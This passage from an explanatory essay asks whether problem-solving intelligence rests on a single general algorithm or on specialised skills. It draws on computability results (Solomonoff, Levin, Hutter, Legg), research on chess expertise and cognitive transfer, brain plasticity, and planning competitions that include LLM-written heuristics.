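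Ebtekar and colleagues similarly ask Goldblum's group what they measure low complexity relative to, and why. They argue that although simple hypotheses have worked on past problems, a learner can infer nothing about new problems from past ones unless it already has a suitable preference.

Their own answer builds on *Solomonoff induction*, a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It treats every possible program as a forecaster and takes a weighted average of their forecasts. A program that is *l* bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ˡ, so each extra bit halves the starting weight. Programs then gain or lose weight according to how well they predict. If a 100-bit program predicts a sequence of zeros and ones perfectly, the average will give the correct next digit a probability below one half at most about 100 times, however long the sequence is.

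Solomonoff induction is a learner that can be described very briefly and can learn any pattern a computer can generate. No computer can run it, because nobody can determine in general which programs will produce more output and which will run forever without producing any. Ebtekar and colleagues keep it as an ideal but give it access to everything the observer already knows, such as a copy of the web, so that programs using this knowledge are short. They prove that another learner can do substantially better only if its code contains further information about the data.

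In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) doubts that this ideal gives much guidance. Any learner a computer can run approximates Solomonoff induction in some language, and every such approximation loses the universality that made the ideal attractive. He would rather researchers work out which assumptions their learners make and where those assumptions hold.

The philosophical problem is real, but the question about planning doesn't depend on solving it. If the domains people care about have short descriptions in familiar languages, one learner can serve many of them, even if no one can prove in advance that the descriptions must be short.

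### Levin's universal search

In 1973, Leonid Levin published a universal method for solving any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Many planning problems qualify, because a program can check a plan by going through its actions one by one. The method runs all possible programs side by side and checks their outputs. A program of *l* bits gets a 2⁻ˡ share of the computing time, so shorter programs get more.

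On an ordinary computer, the search runs in rounds of 2, 4, 8, 16 steps and so on, and every program starts again in each round. Suppose a program of *l* bits solves the problem in *T* steps, including checking the solution. It will finish in the first round that has at least 2ˡ × *T* steps. Because the rounds double in length, all the rounds up to and including that one take at most 4 × 2ˡ × *T* steps in total. Chedid (2017) gives a similar proof in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* and credits it to Solomonoff.

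The factor 2ˡ does not depend on the size of the problem. For example, one program plans deliveries one parcel at a time, and the running time of Levin's search grows no faster with the number of parcels than that program's. If a polynomial-time method for NP-complete problems exists, Levin's search already finds their solutions in polynomial time, even though nobody knows the method.

The factor makes the search impractical. For a program of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, the factor is roughly 10³⁰. If the program takes a thousand steps, the search may take more than 10³³ steps, or tens of quadrillions of years at a billion steps a second. Most useful planning programs are far longer than 100 bits.

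Each bit of the right program that the searcher already has halves the search time. Chedid recalls that Solomonoff therefore proposed in 1985 that a search program keep its old solutions and refer to them by short names, just as people build on earlier solutions. Suppose a new solution consists of five old routines of 100 bits each. Writing it out takes 500 bits, which multiplies the search time by about 10¹⁵⁰. If the program has a library of 1,000 routines, it can name all five in about 50 bits, and the factor falls to about 10¹⁵.

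*The New AI*, an overview by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, describes a related method. When its search finds a program that works, the method raises that program's probability for later problems. A less general version has solved some learning tasks. Both proposals fit the general-learner view because they combine a short, general search with a growing stock of acquired skills. However, they save time only if the solutions to new problems resemble the old solutions.

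### Hutter's algorithm

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, found a way to avoid Levin's enormous multiplying factor. His algorithm needs a formal definition of the problem, which can be any correct program for it, however slow. It then does three jobs at once:

- With 10 per cent of the computing time, it goes through all possible proofs in a system of logic. It looks for proofs that some other program always gives the same answers and always finishes within a certain time limit.
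- With another 10 per cent, it calculates these limits for the case at hand and records which program has the lowest.
- With the remaining 80 per cent, it runs the best program found so far for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, switching whenever a better program turns up.

Hutter proved that for every program with such a proof, the total time is at most

5*t* + *d* × (the time it takes to calculate *t*) + *c*,

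where *t* is the program's time limit and *d* and *c* don't depend on the size of the case. The 5 comes from the third job. Because of the restarts, finishing the best program can take up to four times its limit, and with only 80 per cent of the computing time this becomes five.

Hutter's example is matrix multiplication. The textbook method for multiplying two matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns takes about 2*n*³ steps, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes a number proportional to *n*²·⁸¹. If an undiscovered method provably needs only about *n*² log *n* steps, Hutter's algorithm will take at most about five times as long on large enough matrices.

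But "large enough" is larger than anything physically possible. The term *c* roughly doubles with each additional bit in the proof. For a proof of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters, *c* is above 10³⁰⁰ steps by Hutter's formula. The algorithm could save its list of proofs and run these steps only once, but no computer could finish them even once. Hutter's guarantee also covers only programs that somebody could prove correct. A huge multiplying factor returns for problems such as the travelling salesman, where good time limits are hard to calculate. The algorithm doesn't help with problems that lack a precise definition.

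Hutter also showed that the program can be short. If the starting definition is as short as possible, the resulting program is close in length to the shortest one that provably solves the problem, and it keeps the same speed guarantee. Speed on extremely large problems therefore doesn't require long, intricate programs. This weakens the argument that the patchwork view is right because matrix multiplication methods keep growing more complex. In principle a short program could find such methods itself, and people write them down because the search would take too long. But the dispute is about problems of realistic size, and for those the search time is a very good reason to have a patchwork.

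A general solution to well-defined problems therefore exists in theory, but its overhead makes it useless in practice. Hutter asked whether the programs that are fastest on extremely large problems will usually be slow on problems of practical size. Levin's search, fast matrix multiplication and Hutter's own algorithm all suggested that they would, though he thought this might only reflect what people had managed to invent.

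### Legg's theorem

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg proved a result that seems to favour the patchwork view. He considered programs that take the start of an endless sequence of zeros and ones and predict the next digit. A predictor *learns* a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, with no limit on the time, memory or data it uses. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions. Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must have a complexity of at least about *n*.

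The proof constructs a sequence on which the predictor is wrong every time. The first digit is the opposite of the predictor's first guess, and each later digit is the opposite of its guess given the digits so far. For instance, a predictor that guesses 0 at first and then always repeats the last digit will get every digit of 101010… wrong, even though the sequence follows a simple pattern.

The program that generates this sequence consists of the predictor plus a few fixed instructions for reversing its guesses. The sequence is therefore at most slightly more complex than the predictor. But if the predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*, this one must have a complexity above *n*, because the predictor never learns it. The predictor's complexity must then be at least *n* minus the length of those instructions. Guessing at random doesn't help, because the program can always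 choose the digit to which the predictor gives the lower probability. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used a similar construction in 1963 to show that no computable method of prediction can detect every computable pattern.

Legg concluded that very powerful predictors must be complex and that no elegant, highly general theory of how to build them exists. He also proved that, for any reasonable system of axioms, nobody can prove that a particular program learns to predict every sequence of complexity up to *n* once *n* exceeds some limit. That limit is probably around 1,000.

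Other results in Legg's paper show that this result doesn't prove that general problem-solving needs a long program full of special cases. One is that a simple predictor can learn sequences far more complex than itself. For example, a sequence of a million random bits followed by zeros forever has a complexity of about a million bits, but a predictor that always guesses 0 will learn it. A slightly more sophisticated predictor can learn every sequence that repeats a block of digits, however long and irregular the block is. In these cases, the complexity comes from the data and doesn't have to be built into the predictor.

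The complex predictor that Legg constructs is also a single general method rather than a patchwork. To learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*, it runs all programs of up to *n* bits in parallel and follows the first one whose output matches the data. Some programs permanently stop producing digits, so the predictor needs a rule for how long to wait. Legg builds in one number, the count of programs of up to *n* bits that keep producing digits forever. Once that many programs have produced enough digits, the predictor can stop waiting for the others. The number takes about *n* bits to write down and accounts for nearly all of the predictor's complexity. The rest is a short search program that contains no knowledge of any domain.

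Even that number is necessary only for sequences that take extremely long to generate. Legg proved that one short predictor of fixed length can learn every sequence for which some program produces the first *n* digits in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all large enough *n*. After seeing *n* digits, the predictor runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and predicts the next digit using the first program whose output matches the digits seen so far. The sequences that require a complex predictor take even longer to generate, so nobody will meet one in practice.

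The short predictor is again too slow to use. After only 100 digits, it needs around 10⁶⁰ steps to predict the next one. Legg's construction is a more serious problem for fast predictors, because the sequence that defeats one takes hardly longer to generate than the predictor takes to guess. So no fast predictor can learn every sequence that is quick to generate. But an adversary has to design the defeating sequence around the particular predictor, and few domains apart from cryptography contain sequences like that.

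### LeCun, Hassabis and the meaning of "general"

These theorems became part of a public argument in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes LeCun as saying on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He thinks human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. He gave the example of chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they can't remember and explore enough possible moves.

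Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Citing the no-free-lunch theorem, he accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he argued that in theory a general system can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he called human brains and large AI models approximate Turing machines. On chess, he found it more remarkable that people had invented the game at all.

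LeCun and three colleagues developed his side in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that researchers should stop aiming for general intelligence and aim instead for *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, AI that can learn to surpass people at anything people do and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new tasks. They answer Hassabis that even if brains are roughly Turing machines, brains have too little time, memory and attention to handle more than a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

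That answer is correct, and the no-free-lunch theorem supports it. But Goldfeder and colleagues also use the theorem to make a much stronger claim, that a system specialised in one task will beat one that covers many. They write that the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry. For the theorem to support this claim, it would have to apply to real tasks, but it applies only to an average over all possible tasks, most of which are noise. A learner that prefers simple patterns is specialised relative to the set of all functions, yet it may still work for proteins, laundry and most other things people care about.

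Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with a fixed amount of energy must do worse at each task if it divides that energy among many. This is true if the tasks have nothing in common, but when tasks share structure, work on one can help with another. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that this sometimes happens when a single network trains on several tasks. They also cite Bylander's proof that planning is PSPACE-complete, but this argument has a similar gap because the proof is only about the worst case.

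Hassabis's claim doesn't follow from the fact that a Turing machine can run any program, because running a program is different from discovering it. The results of Putnam and Legg show that no single program can learn every computable sequence from data, so his claim is false if he meant it literally. It is nearly true, though, because Legg's short predictor learns every sequence that anyone could generate in practice. The claim's weak point is the phrase "given enough time", because Legg's predictor, Levin's search and Hutter's algorithm are extremely general but need far more time than anyone will ever have. Their existence doesn't show that a general method can be efficient, which the single-algorithm view requires.

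The two sides are closer than the insults suggest. Goldfeder and colleagues accept what the computer scientist Richard Sutton called the bitter lesson, that methods using more computing power tend to beat methods relying on human knowledge of a domain. They expect engineers to need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a system that predicts how proteins fold, though they also expect the system to do better if it concentrates on proteins. Their position is close to the general-learner view, except that they doubt any single architecture will be the best learner for everything.

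## What human and animal intelligence shows

Levin's search and Hutter's algorithm are general but far too slow to run. People can learn chess, surgery or bridge-building within years, so a physical system can be both fairly general and fairly fast. The explanation might be a problem-solving method shared across domains, a large stock of separate skills, or a general way of acquiring such skills.

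### What chess masters have learned

A strong chess player might win by searching better or by knowing more. Starting in the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot tried to find out which. *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) reports that he found no large differences between masters and weaker players in how many moves they considered, how far ahead they looked or which search heuristics they used. If anything, masters considered slightly fewer moves, but the moves they considered were better.

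In a memory test, chess masters who saw a position from a real game for about five seconds could put 23 or 24 of its 25 pieces back in the right places. Players below master level did much worse. When the pieces stood on random squares, the masters lost their advantage, so they did not simply have better memories.

Chase and Simon repeated the test with a master, a good club player and a beginner. They took positions from 20 published games and made eight more by shuffling the pieces. Each player looked at a board for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. In real positions with about 25 pieces, the master placed 16 correctly at the first attempt, the club player eight and the beginner four. On the shuffled boards, all three did worse than the beginner had done on real ones, and the master was no better than the others.

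The researchers also timed the pauses between pieces. Pieces placed within two seconds of each other were usually related; for example, they stood side by side, or one defended the other. After a longer pause, the next piece was seldom closely related to the last. Chase and Simon concluded that players remember a position as a few familiar groups, or *chunks*. The master's first chunk in such positions averaged 3.8 pieces, against 2.6 for the club player and 2.4 for the beginner. Of the 77 chunks examined in detail, 60 belonged to three common types, such as a chain of pawns or a castled king. The master also recalled more chunks than the others, which the researchers had not expected and could not fully explain.

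The usual estimate is that a chess master knows about 50,000 chunks. These chunks are very specific. Players recall a position less well when it is mirrored, which suggests that a chunk includes the squares its pieces stand on.

Stronger chess players have a small advantage even with random positions, although textbooks went on to report that experts have none with random material. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) compared 13 experiments and found that the strongest players had recalled random positions better than the weakest in 12 of them. The exception was Chase and Simon's own experiment, which had only three players. A player rated 400 points above an opponent, enough to score about 91 per cent against them, recalls about one more piece from a random position and five more from a real one.

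Chunks can also explain the small advantage on shuffled boards, because a player who knows more patterns will find more of them there by chance. The same thing happened in Gobet and Simon's computer simulations. In *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory*, Gobet and Waters tested 36 players and found that the advantage persists even when the experimenter also randomises which pieces are on the board.

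These experiments measure memory, not the ability to find good moves. Still, if masters search no more than weaker players, their store of patterns is the most likely reason they look at better moves. This fits Feigenbaum's hypothesis that problem-solving power comes mainly from specialist knowledge. But it doesn't favour the patchwork view over the general-learner view, because masters learn their patterns over about ten years of practice. Experts in Go, bridge, electronics, programming and basketball have a similar memory advantage in their own fields, so one learning process may produce a different stock of patterns in each.

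### Whether skills carry over

If learning chess improved a shared problem-solving method, it should also help with mathematics. Psychologists call improvement in a loosely related field *far transfer* and improvement in a closely related one *near transfer*. In 1901, Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed that transfer depends on how many elements two tasks have in common, which would make far transfer rare.

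Sala and Gobet (2017) report in *Does Far Transfer Exist?* that chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of cognitive ability, which is equivalent to seven or eight IQ points. But people who do well on such tests may be more likely to take up chess and stay with it. To find out whether chess has any effect, researchers have to teach it to some children and compare them with others. Sala and Gobet pooled such experiments and found that chess lessons seemed to raise children's scores on cognitive and school tests by 0.34 standard deviations. The gain was 0.16 for music lessons and 0.12 for exercises in working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and manipulate it.

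Some of the gain could come from the excitement of a new activity or from expecting to improve. Good experiments therefore have an *active control group*, which does some other demanding activity. When the control group carried on as usual, the gain from music was 0.25 and the gain from working-memory training was 0.18. With active control groups, these fell to 0.03 and 0.05. Near transfer did not shrink in this way, as working-memory training raised scores on other memory tests by 0.44 even against an active control group.

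Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, then combined several meta-analyses covering almost 22,000 participants. They excluded many weak studies, such as those that had not tested people before the training, and the gain from chess fell from 0.34 to 0.13. They also corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to publish positive results more often than negative ones. The far-transfer gains, in standard deviations, were as follows:

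| Training | All control groups | Active control groups | Active, corrected for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, children | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Music, children | 0.19 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| Working memory, children without learning disabilities | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Working memory, adults | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Action video games, adults | 0.08 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Average, including five other groups | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

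Sala and colleagues made too strong a claim when they called the lack of far transfer "an invariant of human cognition". Only three of the chess studies had an active control group, and when the corrected estimates disagreed and none clearly differed from zero, the researchers generally chose the one closest to zero. But even without the correction, the average gain is only 0.04 standard deviations, or less than one IQ point.

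Researchers still disagree about music. Bigand and Tillmann (2022) reanalysed the data from a later study by Sala and Gobet and found a gain of 0.23. They argued that the original analysis had excluded near-transfer results for the music groups but kept them for the active control groups. Gobet and Sala (2023), in *Cognitive Training*, still put the overall effect of far transfer at zero. Even if Bigand and Tillmann are right, the gain is only three or four IQ points.

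People who can do arithmetic in one setting may fail to do it in another. For *Children’s arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) had researchers pose as customers in Indian markets. They bought odd quantities of two goods from children who worked there and paid with a large note. In Delhi, at least 96 per cent of the children worked out the cost and change correctly within two tries, almost always in their heads, but only 15 per cent could divide a three-digit number by a one-digit number on a school test. Among pupils who did not sell in markets, 56 per cent could do the division, but only 51 to 69 per cent got each purchase right in a pretend market, even with paper and no time limit. The two groups differed in other ways, including how much schooling they had. Even so, the market children did worse in hypothetical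 sales as the problems became less familiar. With their own goods, 96 per cent were correct at the usual price and 88 per cent at a new price, but only 61 per cent were correct with two goods sold in unfamiliar units.

When far transfer does occur, the tasks often have something in common. Gilbert and Kim (2026), in *Mapping the Mechanisms of Interdisciplinary Learning Transfer from Reading to Math Achievement*, studied a trial in 30 American schools. Children who followed a reading programme for three years did better in mathematics 14 months later than children who followed it for one year. The mathematics test consisted mostly of word problems, and Gilbert and Kim attributed about half of the gain to better reading.

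General schooling has a broader effect. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, in *How much does education improve intelligence?* (2018), analysed data on more than 600,000 people and found that an extra year of education adds about one to five IQ points. The gains appeared in every broad type of ability they studied. But a year of school covers many subjects over hundreds of hours, so it may improve many abilities separately.

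Weak far transfer counts against the single-algorithm view, but the general-learner and patchwork views both predict it. A defender of the single-algorithm view could reply that the shared method is inborn and doesn't improve with practice, just as a computer's processor doesn't get faster with use. If people differ in how good their shared method is, those differences should then affect their performance on every kind of test.

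### Why people who do well on one test do well on others

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. For example, people with large vocabularies tend to be better than average at remembering numbers and at rotating shapes in their heads. The psychologist Charles Spearman described such correlations in 1904 and proposed that they come from a single general ability, *g*. Later researchers have found positive correlations in nearly every large set of mental tests. The *g factor*, the combination of scores that best captures what the tests share, typically accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the differences between people's scores.

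But tests can correlate without a general ability. Someone with a bad leg will do badly at almost any sport, from table tennis to boxing, and a commenter under the online essay *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* thought this made it obvious that general sporting ability exists. Yet the results would correlate even if sporting ability consisted of many separate parts, because all these sports use the legs.

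The psychologist Godfrey Thomson worked out this idea mathematically, beginning in 1916. Suppose the mind has 100 independent abilities and each test draws on 50 of them, chosen at random. Two tests will then share about 25 abilities. If a score is the sum of the abilities the test uses, and all abilities vary equally between people, the correlation between two tests is the number of abilities they share divided by the number each uses, which is about 25/50, or 0.5. The overlap varies by chance, but most of the correlations will be between 0.4 and 0.6. With ten such tests, the combination of scores that best summarises them will account for about 55 per cent of the variation, even though this mind has no general ability.

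So the correlations alone can't show whether Spearman or Thomson was right. The transfer experiments constrain both theories. If practising one test improved all 50 of its abilities equally, a second test that shared 25 of them would gain half as much. If practice improved *g*, every test would gain. Neither happens, so practice must mainly improve something specific to the task, such as chess chunks, and whatever connects the tests must be hard to train.

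Even if people have a real general ability, it need not come from a general algorithm. If a hundred computers ran the same thousand unrelated programs but differed in processor speed, the faster ones would do better on every program. Their scores would show a very strong general factor even though the programs had no method in common. Differences in health or in the speed of nerve signals might have a similar effect on people. Conversely, if everyone had the same general algorithm, it would cause no differences between people and so wouldn't show up in the correlations. The *g* factor is therefore weak evidence about whether the mind relies on a general algorithm, and correlations between AI systems' benchmark scores are weak evidence for the same reason.

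### Specialised regions in a uniform cortex

Brain injuries provide more direct evidence about how the mind is organised. After damage to certain areas on the underside of the brain, some people can't recognise faces, even those of their own family, but still recognise most objects. This condition is called *prosopagnosia*, or face blindness. A very few patients have the opposite problem and recognise faces but not objects, so the difference can't just be that faces are harder to tell apart. Adults therefore can't be using exactly the same machinery for both.

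Learning helps create this kind of specialisation. At six months, babies tell monkey faces apart about as well as human faces, but by nine months they are better with human ones. Literate adults also have a brain region that responds strongly to written words. Evolution can't have produced it for reading, because writing is only about 5,000 years old. A specialised region in an adult brain may therefore be the product of a general learner.

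The structure of the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, supports this interpretation. Most of it has six layers, with similar kinds of cells and connections throughout. In 1978, the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that every part of the cortex carries out the same basic procedure, and that regions do different jobs mainly because their inputs and outputs differ.

To test whether the part of the brain that normally handles sound could handle sight, neuroscientists redirected nerves from the eyes of newborn ferrets to it. Cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the ferrets reacted to the signals as light rather than sound. In people who have been blind since early childhood, the visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille. One woman who had been blind from birth lost her ability to read Braille after strokes damaged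 this area, though she could still feel the dots.

Such cases are strong evidence against the idea that each region has a fixed program for one task. But the flexibility has limits. One boy suffered damage to both sides of his visual system when he was a day old, and at 16 he still could not recognise faces, because the healthy parts of his cortex had not learned to take over the task. In people born blind, the usual face region responds when they feel a face with their hands, which suggests that inborn connections help determine what each region learns. Other parts of the brain, such as the cerebellum, also have a very different structure from the cortex.

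Most of this evidence is about perception, and a shared way of learning to see and hear might not extend to planning. Overall, the evidence fits a general learner with a good deal of inherited structure. A commenter under *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* similarly proposed that people have a general ability to acquire skills, but learn most easily when they can translate a subject into a form that the brain already handles well.

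### Evolution and culture

Evolution can produce specialised intelligence. Clark's nutcracker, a North American bird, hides tens of thousands of seeds each autumn and finds many of them months later. In laboratory tests it remembers locations better than related birds that depend less on stored food, but it doesn't remember colours any better than they do.

Human abilities are harder to explain in this way. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees only six or seven million years ago, and the human brain has mostly the same parts as a chimpanzee's but is about three times as large. Under the same essay, another commenter pointed out that people can specialise in hundreds of fields, such as chemical engineering and programming, for which evolution had no time to produce special abilities. This is a strong argument against a patchwork of inherited skills, but it doesn't show whether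 people have a single problem-solving algorithm or a general learner, since either could handle new fields.

The short time since the human and chimpanzee lines split does not settle the question, because it left room for many small adjustments as well as a few important ones. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 35 million single letters, and roughly half of those changes occurred on the human side. Most of these probably have no effect, but if even 2 per cent do, that is about 350,000 changes.

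The essay's author replied that humanity took a long time to reach its present power and did so by building on earlier achievements. This resembles Hanson's cultural explanation for the human lead over chimpanzees. In 1861, the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died in the Australian interior, where Aboriginal people lived on the same fern the explorers were eating. The explorers probably didn't know how to prepare it safely. They were presumably no less intelligent than the people around them, but they lacked knowledge built up over many generations.

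A comparison of young children with apes also supports the cultural explanation. In 2007, psychologists gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children and chimpanzees did about equally well on problems about space, quantity, and cause and effect, but the children were far better at learning a solution by watching someone else. The children had had two years of human upbringing, so the test doesn't separate inborn ability from experience. But it suggests that much of the human advantage in solving practical problems develops later, with the help of other people.

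Learning from others is a general ability, and it could be compact. But it also makes the speed at which people learn weaker evidence for an efficient general problem-solver. A student can learn calculus in a year because mathematicians spent centuries working it out. That speed is good evidence that a general learner can pick up existing methods quickly, but much weaker evidence that it can discover new ones quickly.

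## Contests between general planning programs and domain-specific ones

A person's general problem-solving method is hard to separate from their years of accumulated knowledge, but researchers can compare the two directly in computer programs. They can give one planner only the rules of a domain, give another the rules and an expert's advice, and test both on the same problems.

### How a general planner chooses its next action

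A domain-independent planner starts from a file that lists the objects, the starting state, the goal, and the preconditions and effects of each action. It doesn't use the meanings of the names in the file, so it would work just as well if someone replaced "van" and "parcel" with arbitrary codes.

The planner has to derive its heuristic from this file alone. In *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*, Geffner (2018) traces the usual way of doing this to an old idea: if you can't solve a problem, solve a simpler one and use its solution as a guide. The most useful simplification in planning, and the one behind the progress after 1998, is to assume that actions never make anything false. The best-known planner to use it became FF (Fast-Forward), which Hoffmann and Nebel (2001) explain in *The FF Planning System*.

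Take the van problem again. The van and parcel A are at the depot, parcel B is at the shop, A has to go to the clinic and B to the depot. FF builds its estimate in layers:

1. Three actions are possible at the start: load A, drive to the clinic and drive to the shop. FF adds the effects of all three and deletes nothing. The van is now in all three places, and A is both at the depot and in the van.
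2. This makes it possible to unload A at the clinic and to load B at the shop.
3. With B in the van, and the van still "at" the depot, it is possible to unload B there. Both goals are now true.
4. FF works backwards from the goals and keeps only the actions it needs. There are six, so the estimate is six.

Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard even in this simplified world, as Hoffmann notes, so FF accepts a plan that may be longer than necessary.

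To choose a real action, FF makes the same calculation for each state it could reach next:

| First action | Estimated actions left | Actions really left |
|---|---|---|
| Load parcel A | 5 | 6 |
| Drive to the shop | 6 | 6 |
| Drive to the clinic | 6 | 7 |

FF loads the parcel. The estimates are imperfect, since going to the shop first is just as good, but they keep FF from driving the van to the clinic empty. GPS had no good basis for that choice. After loading, no single action brings the estimate below five, so FF searches further ahead until it finds a state with a lower estimate, two actions away, with A unloaded at the clinic.

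The simplification can also hide serious problems. The imaginary van never runs out of fuel, so the estimate doesn't reflect the risk that a real van with limited fuel will be stranded. When FF's quick search fails for such reasons, FF starts again from the beginning with a slower, more thorough search.

FF contains no facts about any particular domain, but Hoffmann and Nebel designed it by watching how it did on eight common test domains, and they acknowledged that this biased it towards those examples. They also noted that a program could find some plan in polynomial time in almost all the test domains of the day. FF's success is therefore evidence about problems with a fairly simple structure.

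### The competition of 2002

Planning researchers have held international competitions since 1998. FF outperformed every other fully automatic planner in 2000. In 2002, 14 planners took part, including three that could use hand-written advice for each domain. Long and Fox, who organised the 2002 contest, report its results in *The 3rd International Planning Competition* (2003).

*Current Trends in Automated Planning* (Nau, 2007) illustrates the two kinds of advice that the three hand-coded planners used. TLPlan and TALplanner used rules that rule out foolish options. For a crane moving containers, one rule is never to pick up the top container of a pile unless something in that pile has to go elsewhere. SHOP2 used recipes for breaking a task into smaller ones. A recipe for a long journey might be to buy a ticket, get to the airport, fly, and travel from the arrival airport to the final destination.

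| Planner | Advice for each domain | Problems tried | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLPlan | Hand-written | 894 | 894 |
| SHOP2 | Hand-written | 904 | 899 |
| TALplanner | Hand-written | 610 | 610 |
| LPG | None | 428 | 372 |
| MIPS | None | 508 | 331 |
| FF | None | 284 | 237 |

These totals exaggerate the gap, because the hand-coded planners had 904 problems available and the automatic ones had only 508. The organisers had set a separate collection of large problems for the hand-coded planners. Long and Fox write that the large problems were beyond all the automatic planners, although FF tried 76 of them and solved 70.

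The gap in the number of problems solved nearly disappears on small problems without numbers or durations. TLPlan solved all 102 such problems in Long and Fox's comparison, and FF solved 97. TLPlan was consistently faster, but its plans were not reliably shorter. In one group of problems with timed actions, LPG's plans were consistently better than TLPlan's. In several domains, TLPlan's rules seemed to rule out no more states than an FF-style heuristic would. TLPlan may have been faster because checking a rule takes less time than building an imaginary plan for every state, but Long and Fox left the question open.

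Advice made a much larger difference when the formal goal left out most of what people wanted. In one set of satellite problems, the formal goals were trivial, such as pointing each satellite at a certain target by the end, but the judges scored plans by how much data the satellites collected along the way. FF met the formal goals with short plans that collected no data. TLPlan and SHOP2, which used human-written advice about collecting data, did far better.

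The organisers had also hoped to measure how much work went into the advice, but found no useful way to. Competitors with hand-coded planners had about two months to study the domains and to write and test their rules. At least one competitor said the results would have been significantly worse with less time. The contest therefore compared automatic programs with programs combined with human experts, and nobody knows how much of the lead came from each expert.

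Nau, whose group built SHOP2, gives a more favourable summary than Long and Fox's analysis supports. He writes that planners using hand-written advice solved the most problems in 2000 and 2002, solved them fastest and usually found better solutions. None entered in 2004 or 2006. According to Nau, writing the advice was too much trouble except to make a point, and the developers felt they had already made it. When a speaker at a 2005 conference proposed a separate contest for planners with recipes, several people in the audience objected that using domain knowledge was a kind of cheating. This puzzled researchers in engineering and operations research, who saw no reason to ignore what they knew about a problem.

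Builders of planners for oil spills and space missions had already made a broader case for giving planners domain knowledge. Protecting a coast from a spill can require moving thousands of feet of floating barrier from several warehouses before the oil arrives, while officials keep changing the priorities. The general planners of the time handled quantities and simultaneous activities badly. They might also have to start again whenever the situation changed, whereas a planner that recorded which steps served which goals could repair its plan. Planners with recipes had worked in domains with thousands of objects, at a time when a showpiece problem for general planners had nine packages, five trucks and two aircraft.

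Much of this case concerns limits on what general planners can represent, and those limits are not permanent. The competitions added durations and resources in 2002 and preferences by 2006. The satellite problems support a different part of the case, which is that people still have to tell a general planner what they value, even though it can work out how to reach a goal.

### Language models as the experts

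By 2025, a language model could write the advice. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) asked several models to write a heuristic, as a short Python program, for each of eight domains. The prompt included the domain's rules, two sample problems and example heuristics for two other domains. Each model wrote 25 candidates per domain. The researchers tried them on 99 training problems, kept the best and tested it on 90 new problems, most of them much larger. In Blocksworld, the largest training problem had 29 blocks and the largest test problem had 488.

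The model only supplied the heuristic. An ordinary search program, Pyperplan, used it to look for a plan, so a bad heuristic could waste time but could not produce an invalid plan. Pyperplan is a slow planner written for teaching. It solved 243 of the 720 test problems with the FF heuristic and 373 with heuristics from the model DeepSeek R1.

Corrêa and colleagues also tested six general heuristics in Fast Downward, a highly optimised planner written in C++. The best of these overall was the additive heuristic, which is cruder than FF's because it estimates the cost of each goal separately and adds up the results. If two goals depend on the same preparatory step, it counts that step twice. The numbers of problems solved, out of 90 in each domain, were as follows:

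| Domain | FF, C++ | Additive, C++ | Best of six general heuristics, C++ | DeepSeek R1's heuristic, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 27 | 44 | 44 | 66 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 25 | 29 | 29 | 22 |
| Floortile (painting floors) | 12 | 14 | 14 | 4 |
| Miconic (running lifts) | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 34 | 33 | 41 | 32 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 36 | 33 | 43 | 30 |
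| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 30 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 41 | 51 | 54 | 59 |
| **Total** | **295** | **324** | **345** | **373** |

DeepSeek R1's heuristics lead the additive heuristic overall only because of Blocksworld and Spanner. In the other six domains together, the additive heuristic solved 250 problems and DeepSeek R1's heuristics solved 237. But DeepSeek R1's heuristics ran in Pyperplan, a slow Python planner, which put them at a disadvantage. When FF also ran in Pyperplan, it solved 189 problems in those six domains.

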